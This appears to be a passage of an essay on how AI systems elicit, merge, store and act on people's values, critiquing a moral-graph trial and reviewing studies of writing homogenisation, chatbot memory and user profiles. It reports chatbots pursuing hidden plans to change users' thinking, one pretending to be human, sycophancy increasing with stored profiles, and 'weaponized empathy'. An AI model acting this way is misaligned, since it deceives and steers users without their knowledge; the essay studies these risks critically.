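The software kept a pool of shared cards, initially empty. When a participant finished the interview, GPT-4 wrote a card for them but didn't show it yet. The software converted the card's list of things to look out for into numbers that represent its meaning, and used these to find the most similar cards in the pool. GPT-4 then judged whether any of them expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw that card instead of their own and was asked how well it represented what they cared about. If none did, the software added the new card to the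 pool.

GPT-4 was supposed to merge two cards only if they met four criteria:

1. Someone following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
2. The person behind one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
3. The cards are about equally detailed.
4. The people behind them would see any difference in what the cards list as an oversight, and would agree to correct both cards in the same way.

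These criteria are strict, and they should separate two people who both value honesty but look out for different things. But the second and fourth require predicting what people would say, and GPT-4 made those predictions without asking them. About 485 people reached a card, so each of the 85 values stands for nearly six people on average. Six people seem somewhat unlikely to look out for exactly the same things. They were answering only three questions, which explains some of the overlap. But GPT-4 also wrote every card, and its cards probably resemble one another more than the people do.

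When the researchers checked the merged cards with participants afterwards, 95% felt well represented. But anyone whose card matched an earlier one had seen only the earlier card, so they couldn't compare it with their own. Suppose GPT-4 writes a card for Ruth about noticing when a frightened patient has gone quiet, and the software shows her another nurse's card about being fully present. She would probably say it represents her well, without knowing that her own card mentioned the quiet patient. If Ruth had done her interview first, the other nurse might have approved Ruth's wording instead.

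It would be better to show people both cards in random order, without saying which is theirs, and ask what each one leaves out. If someone really doesn't mind which card they get, merging the two cards is fine.

### Stories about becoming wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. Few people could vote on that in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone moving from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

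The paper shows how GPT-4 wrote one of these stories, for the question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. GPT-4 started with two cards, "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", and described both as really about achievement and personal growth. According to the story it then wrote, the move to curiosity clarified that curiosity can drive achievement better than discipline alone. Finally, it adapted the discipline card to curiosity line by line.

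In the finished story, the narrator used to stick to routines and follow role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy excited them, and they spent hours reading about it without forcing themselves. They conclude that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom, and this became one of the links.

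Answering no after reading that story would be odd, because discipline brings the narrator only exhaustion, curiosity brings only pleasure, and the last line gives the reader the conclusion. The story also assumes that both values are about achievement. But a parent might want discipline because it teaches a child to do boring things that other people depend on, and curiosity is no substitute for that.

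Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases can affect the stories, and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope to replace the stories with real changes of mind from the interviews. At least one interview in the trial included such a change. The Christian participant described changing her mind about abortion after college, but her card left it out.

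An obvious test, which they don't report, is to tell each story in reverse. Here is an invented version:

> I used to believe that curiosity was the key to success. I took up astronomy, then the guitar, then Italian, and dropped each one when it stopped being exciting. Then a friend asked me to join a band that practised every Tuesday, whether we felt like it or not. By spring I could actually play, and I loved it more than ever. I realised that discipline had helped me make something of my curiosity.

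Half the participants would read the original story and half the reversed one. If 80% of the first group and 75% of the second thought the narrator had become wiser, both groups would mostly be responding to a well-told story, and the graph shouldn't have a link in either direction. If the figures were 80% and 30%, the link in the original direction would have good support. Taylor borrowed this check from MacIntyre, who asks whether someone could just as plausibly describe the opposite change as a gain.

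The Meaning Alignment Institute set a similar requirement in *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial. It hoped a far more capable AI could one day extend the moral graph, provided the AI couldn't write moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. Reversing the stories would show whether GPT-4 could already write such reasoning in 2023.

The institute kept a link only if few people thought it should run the other way and the answers weren't too scattered. Of 71 possible links with enough votes, it dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. It also found cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged a third one wiser. The institute concludes that people disagree about values less than they seem to, because they mistake slogans for values. That may be true, and participants didn't rank everything. For example,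 they judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment better than the other. But you would also expect very little disagreement if most voters had just read a persuasive story that favoured one side.

### Ranking the values

To find the top values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages. It scores each card by the share of time that someone moving from card to card would spend on it in the long run. At each step, this person has an 85% chance (a common setting) of following a link to a wiser value and a 15% chance of jumping to a random card. If no link leads onward, they always jump to a random card.

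Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A:

| Value | Direct wins | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.18 |
| A | 1 | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | 0.47 |

A and D tie on direct wins, but PageRank puts D first because D beat a value that had beaten another. This assumes that D is also wiser than B, although nobody compared them. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold over one such step but needs more research.

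They compare the method to recruiting someone for an unusual job. If everyone in the world votes for a candidate, the winner will be someone famous, but if everyone names the best person they know and you follow the referrals, you may reach an expert. Their evidence comes from the abortion question. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value these interviews produced most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people voted, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

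This is an advantage over a vote, because people with relevant experience had more influence without anyone having to appoint them as experts. But it is only one value, and only 22% of those 60 interviews led to it. The 60 interviews produced 20 different values, so experience didn't lead everyone to the same one. The Christian participant who said she would have had an abortion in college may well have been among the 60.

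PageRank also spreads mistakes. If a fairer story had reversed the link between A and D, A would have scored 0.57, and D would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.21, level with B. So one persuasive story can change the ranking of values it doesn't mention.

The Christian participant's card, "Religious Adherence", ended up in a part of the graph about religion. The winning value there was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Voters judged cards and stories, not interviews. Her card left out how her faith had matured, so it may have lost partly because GPT-4 had summarised her badly.

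The winning value also differs from her stated belief that the Bible tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance, because it gives weight to personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a further reduction in ideology, but she might see it as watering down her faith.

The paper isn't clear about whether people like her accepted the result. In the main text, participants saw their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. An appendix cites the same part of the paper for a different claim, that 89% of people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. But people can think their value was placed fairly and still believe the wrong value won. Edelman and colleagues later give a third version, in which 89% thought both the process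 and the output were fair. Going by the question in the main text, the figure supports only the claim that participants thought their value's position was fair.

### When AI help makes writing alike

People's statements can also become alike before anyone merges them, if the same AI helps everyone write. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone and others had autocomplete from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

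The researchers scored how similar the texts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. On average, an Indian's text and an American's text on the same topic scored 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts by people from the same country became more alike too. The convergence between countries came mostly from the AI bringing Indians' writing closer to Americans' natural style.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written alone and 83.5% for texts written with AI. For the e-mails, which don't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always answering "India" would have been right about 55% of the time. The AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries, so it hadn't just corrected the Indians' grammar.

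One person writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Someone writing alone about biryani described the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle. A text written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

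There is much less evidence that the AI changed what people liked. None of the Indians who wrote alone chose sushi as their favourite food, but it appeared in 3 of the 36 Indian essays on food written with AI. Christmas appeared in 3 of 24 essays written alone and 5 of 36 written with AI, which is nearly the same share. Agarwal and colleagues say their sample is too small for strong conclusions about this.

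Other research also finds that writing becomes more alike when people use AI, and some of it suggests that the effect depends on how they use it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who had let the AI write much of the text were very similar in meaning. Essays by people who used it mainly for information or advice were about as varied as those written without it. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start, but the result fits the advice to let an AI ask questions and comment without writing. Editing an AI draft doesn't fully restore the variety. Baumler and colleagues found that people's edited AI drafts were closer in style to other people's edited AI drafts than to what they had written alone.

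### Similar words and similar values

None of these experiments shows that people's values became more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) separates variety in expression from variety in perspectives, beliefs and values, and one can be lost without the other. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same. Values can also shift without converging, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where people's priorities moved in a common direction but their rankings didn't detectably become more alike.

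Four pairs of nurses show how wording and values can come apart:

| | Similar values | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | Both write "patients come first", and both mean sitting with the frightened ones | Both write "patients come first", but one means sitting with the frightened ones and the other means hiring more staff |
| **Different wording** | One writes "I'm sick of telling people five minutes" and the other writes "an unhurried ward" | One writes "fix the rota" and the other writes "I want my weekends" |

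Software that compares wording may merge the two nurses who both write "patients come first" but mean different things. It may also keep apart the two who both want an unhurried ward but word it differently. The first mistake is worse, because once the cards are merged nobody can see that the nurses disagreed.

AI help makes that mistake more likely. Someone who worships Laxmi at Diwali may value devotion, but if the AI's text mentions only family gatherings, a reader would record that they value family. Their values haven't changed, but the record makes them look like everybody else. If they later rely on the record, or if an AI uses it to advise them, the difference could disappear in practice too.

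An AI's suggestions may also favour a narrow range of values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models judged 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so a chatbot is more likely to offer everyone the same few popular values, which few people would object to, than to suggest anything strange.

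Russo and colleagues didn't test whether people adopt the models' values. If people did, the result would be what *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) calls value homogenization, in which AI systems reinforce the dominant values and marginalize alternatives.

### Measuring variety

Counting values is a poor way to measure variety, because it ignores how many people hold each one. A better measure uses Shannon entropy, which is high when people are spread evenly over many values and zero when they all share one. Taking the exponential of the entropy turns it into something easier to interpret:

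Variety = exp(−sum of *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of people who hold a value, and the sum covers all the values. The result is the number of equally common values that would give the same variety.

If 100 nurses are spread evenly over 20 values, each value's share is 0.05 and the score is 20. Suppose software then merges the 20 values into five, with 60 nurses in the largest and 10 in each of the others. The entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 1.23, and the score is about 3.4. The score is below five because most nurses share one value.

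The same calculation shows how little can be learned about the trial from the number 85. If its roughly 485 cards were spread evenly over the 85 values, the score would be 85, but if 401 people shared one value and the other 84 values had one person each, it would again be only 3.4.

A fall from 20 to 3.4 isn't necessarily a loss, because the nurses may have had only four or five values between them and expressed them in 20 ways. Russo and colleagues began with 3,783 expressions of values, including "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother", which they had good reason to merge. Software grouped the expressions, people reviewed the groups, and the result was 60 values.

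Several readers could check whether merging has gone too far by sorting the nurses' original statements by value, without seeing the software's groups. If the readers' groups score 12 and the software's groups score 3.4, the software has probably merged real differences. The readers could also use the same categories to sort the rough lines that nurses wrote before seeing any AI wording. A lower score for the finished cards than for the rough lines would suggest that the dialogue had made the statements more alike. Similarity of wording needs a separate measure, such as the share of words that two statements have in common.

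The variety score has two weaknesses. It treats all values as equally different, so two values about sitting with patients count the same as one about patients and one about obeying God. A lone dissenter also barely affects it. If 99 nurses share a value and one holds another, the score is 1.06, and deleting her statement lowers it only to 1.

### What to merge and what to keep

There is a good case for merging people's statements, because neither a hospital nor an AI can follow 500 private vocabularies. Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI given loose text such as "be helpful" has to work out afresh in each situation what that means, and nobody can predict or check the result. Shared values with definite content let people see which value a decision relied on and object to it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) argues that a shared writing assistant may make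 each person easier to understand while reducing variety across the population.

Merging statements can also be good for the people who made them. Ruth might be glad to learn that 30 other nurses worry about patients who go quiet, and the hospital is more likely to act on 30 cards than on one. About 75% of the trial's participants said they had gained respect for the others, which might not have happened if everyone had kept to their own words.

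The case against merging is strongest where people disagree. In the trial, two values were left unlinked when participants were too divided about which was wiser, and the links in one small loop of circular judgments were ignored. Klingefjord and colleagues chose this because they didn't want to force an answer, and they suggest voting or separate models for conflicts that can't be resolved. But a missing link could also mean that nobody had compared the two values, so a reader can't tell a serious conflict from a gap in the data. Conflicts may also be more common elsewhere. The trial took place in one country, and Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether the method would work for larger and more diverse populations.

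Fortunately, the hospital can merge the cards and still keep what they replaced. Shared values can serve as headings, with each nurse's own statement underneath if she agrees to let others read it. The following rules would prevent most of the losses described above:

- If the software wants to merge a card, its author sees both versions and can refuse.
- A value that only one nurse holds stays on the list, with the number 1 beside it.
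- Conditions stay attached. If a nurse values honesty with patients "unless the family asks me to wait", the heading can say "honesty with patients", but her condition has to be visible too.
- Where nurses disagree about which value is wiser, the record gives the numbers on each side and a reason from each, in the nurses' own words.

Such a record is longer and less tidy than a list of five values, and a busy manager may read only the headings. Someone can still check the headings against the original statements and split one that covers too much. The disagreements matter most when the hospital has to make a decision. If 60 nurses want more time with each patient and 40 want more predictable shifts, the hospital may have to choose between them, and it shouldn't then describe its choice as what its nurses value.

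## Storing, revising and acting on the statement

A saved statement of someone's values can affect later conversations that have nothing to do with values. Chatbots with a memory feature keep short notes about each user. When the user starts a new chat, the system gives the model some or all of these notes along with the new message, so the notes affect what it suggests. If the user takes a suggestion and mentions it later, the system may store that too.

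### How a passing remark becomes a trait

Suppose Denise, the pharmacist, turns down the drug company and keeps using the chatbot with its memory switched on. In the first conversation, she wants to get out of a colleague's leaving party. Her mother has been ill and she is exhausted. "I'm not a people person this week," she says. The chatbot writes a polite excuse, and the system stores the note "Denise is not a people person."

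Two weeks later, she asks what to do with a free Saturday. The chatbot suggests a coastal walk, a museum or a long bath, all to be done alone. She goes for the walk and tells the chatbot she enjoyed it. The system stores "Recharges by spending time alone."

In the third conversation, Denise mentions that the hospital wants her to train new pharmacists. The chatbot says this could drain someone who needs time alone, and that she might prefer updating the dosing guidelines. She is still tired, so this sounds sensible to her. She asks for an e-mail declining the training and sends it unchanged. The new note reads "Turned down teaching to protect independent work."

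In the fourth, she asks for a new statement of what she values at work. The chatbot writes that she values independence and does her best work alone, and mentions the party, the walk and the training. These three are not independent evidence, because the walk and the refusal both followed advice based on the first note, which had left out the words "this week". The statement also omits the funny colleagues she had once said she would miss. She reads it and thinks, by now correctly, that she has become rather solitary.

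Some invented numbers show how strong the false evidence can get. Suppose Denise would normally spend half of her free Saturdays with friends and the other half alone. The chatbot suggests something solitary on ten Saturdays, and she follows the suggestion on six. On the other four she does what she would have done anyway, so she is alone on about two. Her record now shows her alone on about eight Saturdays out of ten, which would seem to justify suggesting another walk. Only the Saturdays when she hadn't asked the chatbot would fairly test what she prefers.

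### Evidence for the loop

Nobody has followed this whole loop in real users, but researchers have studied parts of it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored, using chat histories donated by 80 people. Only 4% followed an explicit request, such as asking ChatGPT to remember something. The researchers searched for trigger words, so they may have missed some requests. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same result for 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's help page, which tells users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

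Most of the notes matched what people had said. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases and 9% as having weak support or none. In one weakly supported case, a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, but the user had only made a request. About half of the notes contained something psychological, usually a desire. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting information over passing moods. However, GPT-4o classified the notes by their wording, so "not a people person" could count as lasting even if Denise had been talking about one bad week.

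Earlier notes may also influence later ones. On average, 70% of a note's words appeared in the user's messages or other notes from the same conversation. The share rose to 84% when the researchers also included notes from past conversations, but some of that rise is unavoidable because a longer text contains more words to match.

There is better evidence that profiles affect advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then tested several models on requests for personal advice, with and without a profile built from each student's chats, and checked whether the replies included any criticism of what the person asking had done. With a profile, uncritical replies rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini,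 while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some of the effect may not depend on knowing the user, because Gemini also became 9% more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student.

In *PersistBench* (2026), turning memory off made all five models tested less sycophantic, though they still failed about 30% of the time. *OP-Bench* (2026) counts a chatbot with memory as failing if it always takes the user's side in moral dilemmas. Such a chatbot might defend Denise's decision not to teach when she would have been better off hearing that her colleagues were counting on her.

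### What a hidden profile looks like

The people who texted the chatbot Day for a month didn't know that it had a plan for each conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) describe showing the plans to 22 participants afterwards. Before each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's whole chat history and wrote a profile, tips on how to talk to them, a list of labelled memories and goals for the session. Day received this material with every message.

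One woman had mentioned that she disliked coffee but drank it every day for the caffeine, and called it a "liquid responsibility". The system labelled this memory "emotional_resonance" and gave Day the goal of exploring the "emotional and philosophical significance" of the habit. The habit may have been worth exploring, since she had also said that the coffee reminded her of her plans. But her answers would then go into the next profile, so a joke about coffee could take up more and more of her profile over time.

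Another profile described "deep-seated guilt", and the tips for Day included gently challenging the person's view that kindness creates a debt. Some people would welcome this from a therapist, but here the person didn't know there was a plan to change how they thought about kindness.

Participants reacted differently to the reveal. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Another didn't care, saying that you can use a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works. A third would rather not have known, because he would keep looking for hooks in the conversation. Twelve of the 22 wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to stop digging on days when they were tired. Twelve said they had acted on Day's suggestions, including a man who took his girlfriend to a bookshop. Day had pretended to be human, which probably made some of the reactions stronger.

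Correcting a chatbot in conversation doesn't always work. One participant asked Day to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend", but it kept saying "boyfriend" because "partner" felt too formal. Yun and colleagues recommend that systems keep their inferences provisional and let people inspect and revise them easily.

### Value capture

A statement can also take over a person's thinking without any hidden notes. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how this happens to people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit version of a value, usually one that is simpler, standardised or numerical. Value capture occurs when they adopt this version unchanged and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

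In one of Nguyen's examples, a couple on holiday with friends refuse to go to the opera because it won't add enough steps to their Fitbits. The step count was clearer to them than the value of art or friendship, though they probably never decided that steps mattered more.

Using a simple measure isn't capture if you stay in charge of it. You can aim for a step count, ask after a few months whether you feel better, and drop the target if you don't. Getting a value from someone else isn't capture either if you adapt it. A friend taught Nguyen to love the thrill of live improvisation in jazz, and Nguyen then worked out which parts of the music mattered to him.

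On this account, captured people are harmed because they stop adjusting their values to their own lives. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks we try out particular aims and learn from boredom, dread or enjoyment whether they suit us. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed for harder and harder climbs and was miserable. He switched to climbing elegantly and began to enjoy it. Someone who treats the difficulty scale as the whole point of climbing can't make that correction. Consent doesn't solve the problem, because a value you chose freely may still fit you badly.

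Institutions have good reasons to prefer values that stay the same across contexts. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only locals could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it far more useful to a distant official but less informative about whether the land can support a family.

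Ruth's values card is more personal than a step count because it comes from her own stories. It has no score to raise, and following it takes judgment, such as noticing when a frightened patient has gone quiet. But the card is explicit and portable, and it stays the same while she changes. If the software has merged it with another nurse's card, she may be living by words that nobody wrote for her. Value capture doesn't require numbers. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen calls the simplified version of a person's values "typically quantified" and says a technology can supply it.

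Nguyen also describes application capture, in which people keep describing their values the same way but let an outside standard decide what counts as living up to them. An academic may still care about wisdom but judge every paper by its citations. Cards may be more prone to this than slogans, because a card lists what to look out for. Ruth could keep saying that she cares about frightened patients but check only the quiet ones, because those are on her card. She could then overlook a frightened man who rings his bell every ten minutes and whom everyone considers a nuisance.

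Nobody has tested whether cards capture people in this way. A card kept in a drawer probably wouldn't, but one that a chatbot brings up in every conversation might. The risk would grow if an app asked Ruth to rate each week how well she had lived by her card, because that would give her a score. A warning might not help much. A United Nations committee published its ranking of countries by quality of life with a long report on how crude the ranking was, but governments mostly ignored the report and competed to rank higher.

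### Letting the AI judge and write

People can also leave the next step to the AI, applying their values to a particular person or decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic.

They call a value judgment distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's values, and an action distorted if it doesn't fit those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest they care about. If a chatbot pressures them into ranking economic needs above the forest without their noticing, their judgment is distorted. If they still want to save the forest but send a public comment written by the chatbot that doesn't say so, their action is distorted.

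A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they looked at how far users left moral questions to the AI. They rated occasionally asking for its opinion as mild, regularly asking it to settle right and wrong as moderate, and systematically relying on its moral judgment as severe. For actions, the scale ran from asking for input on small decisions to handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

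Severe potential for distortion was rare, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations for both value judgments and actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including false beliefs, compared with under 1% for software development. Claude made these ratings. In a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

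In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages, down to the exact wording and emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. They seemed to send each message almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one, sometimes for over 100 exchanges. Some regretted it, writing "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. The researchers found signs of distorted actions like these in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in 1.5 million.

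The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but their method could hardly have detected one, because it counted a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. If a chatbot had given Denise a new value, she would have no reason to complain, because she would be judging the result by that value. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training a chatbot on these ratings could make the problem worse.

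Other people use AI for the same problems but choose their own words. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, mostly Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on relationships. With friends and partners, participants generally took ideas from the AI but wrote the messages themselves, because its wording sounded mechanical.

Even so, some participants doubted that the result was theirs. Coco, a teacher, said AI made her sound like a good communicator, and asked, "is that really me?" She wondered whether people would accept her without it. Another participant worried that everyone would end up handling problems the same way.

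Others thought they had learned something. Jimmy, a car technician, said he had absorbed the lessons and could now manage similar situations alone. Maggie noticed that the AI always started with empathy, explained why it understood her and only then made suggestions, and she began doing much the same with other people. About half of the participants said AI had helped their relationships, and these participants tended to use it less over time, partly because they no longer needed it.

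These are people's own accounts, and the study recruited people who had sought this kind of advice, so it can't show how common either experience is. Still, Maggie could check whether she can do it without the AI. Denise is in a better position if she can explain to her manager herself why she doesn't want to teach than if she can only forward an e-mail from the AI. How often people come back to an elicitation dialogue is also a bad way to judge it.

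### Keeping the statement open

Most of the remedies are fairly simple to build, but they all require some effort from the user, and nobody has tested whether they keep the AI from treating a remark as a trait.

The first is to let people hold their own statements. Denise could keep hers in a file and give it to the chatbot only when she wants advice that takes it into account. The chatbot would then not have it in conversations about free Saturdays. She would have to find the file and paste in the statement each time, and the company could still infer things about her from her chats.

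If the system stores anything, it should ask first and show her the exact text, with its date and source. An entry for her first conversation might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| What Denise said | "I'm not a people person this week" |
| Date | 3 March |
| What she was doing | Asking for an excuse to miss a party |
| Had the chatbot suggested it? | No |
| Advice that has used this entry | None |
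| Expires | 10 March |

Storing her full wording keeps "this week" in the entry, and the fifth row would later show which of her choices followed advice that relied on that entry. The drawback is more interruptions and more reading. Some people will also enjoy the chatbot less once they see what it has written about them, like the participant who didn't want to look for hooks. Yun and colleagues suggest showing such details on request, which makes sense for a chatbot's tactics, but permission to store a value shouldn't depend on whether the user is curious enough to look.

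Entries should also expire. A remark about a mood might last a week and a considered statement six months, though these periods are guesses. People will have to repeat themselves, which is a nuisance for most and a burden for someone who produces words slowly with a communication aid. People should therefore be able to renew an entry with one tap, but the AI should treat the renewal as weak evidence that the entry is still accurate, since people will approve most things already on the screen.

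When a statement of values expires, the AI should interview the person again without showing them the old version. The AI shouldn't see it either, or its questions will lead back to the same answers. Afterwards, the person can compare the two versions and say what has changed and why. This takes another half an hour or so, and it can be unsettling to find that you have contradicted yourself. Some differences will mean nothing, because people use different words each time they describe themselves.

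Deleting an entry has to remove whatever the system built on it. If Denise deletes "not a people person" but the note about protecting independent work remains, the chatbot will keep steering her away from teaching. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a comparison that could help check this, in which a model answers the same question with no profile, with the person's own profile and with a very different person's. After a deletion, the answers Denise gets should look like those given with no profile. The chatbot also has to say that the entry is gone. *OP-Bench* tests whether chatbots confirm memories they don't have, and a chatbot that does so might agree if Denise said, "As you know, I'm not a people person." After deleting the entry, Denise loses some useful advice and can no longer look back at what she used to think.

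Finally, nobody should use the statement to persuade her or sell to her. In their companion study of inferred values, Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them. A recruiter who knew that Denise likes to find out what became of her patients could put that in a job advert, whether or not the job offered it. A ban would also block some suggestions she would welcome, which might include an advert for a job she would love. She might also have to pay for the service, if the company would otherwise have kept it free by selling adverts.

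The ban needs an exception for help she asks for. If Denise decides she does want to teach and tells the chatbot to talk her into it whenever she wavers, it can remind her of her own reasons. That permission should cover only the teaching and should have an end date.
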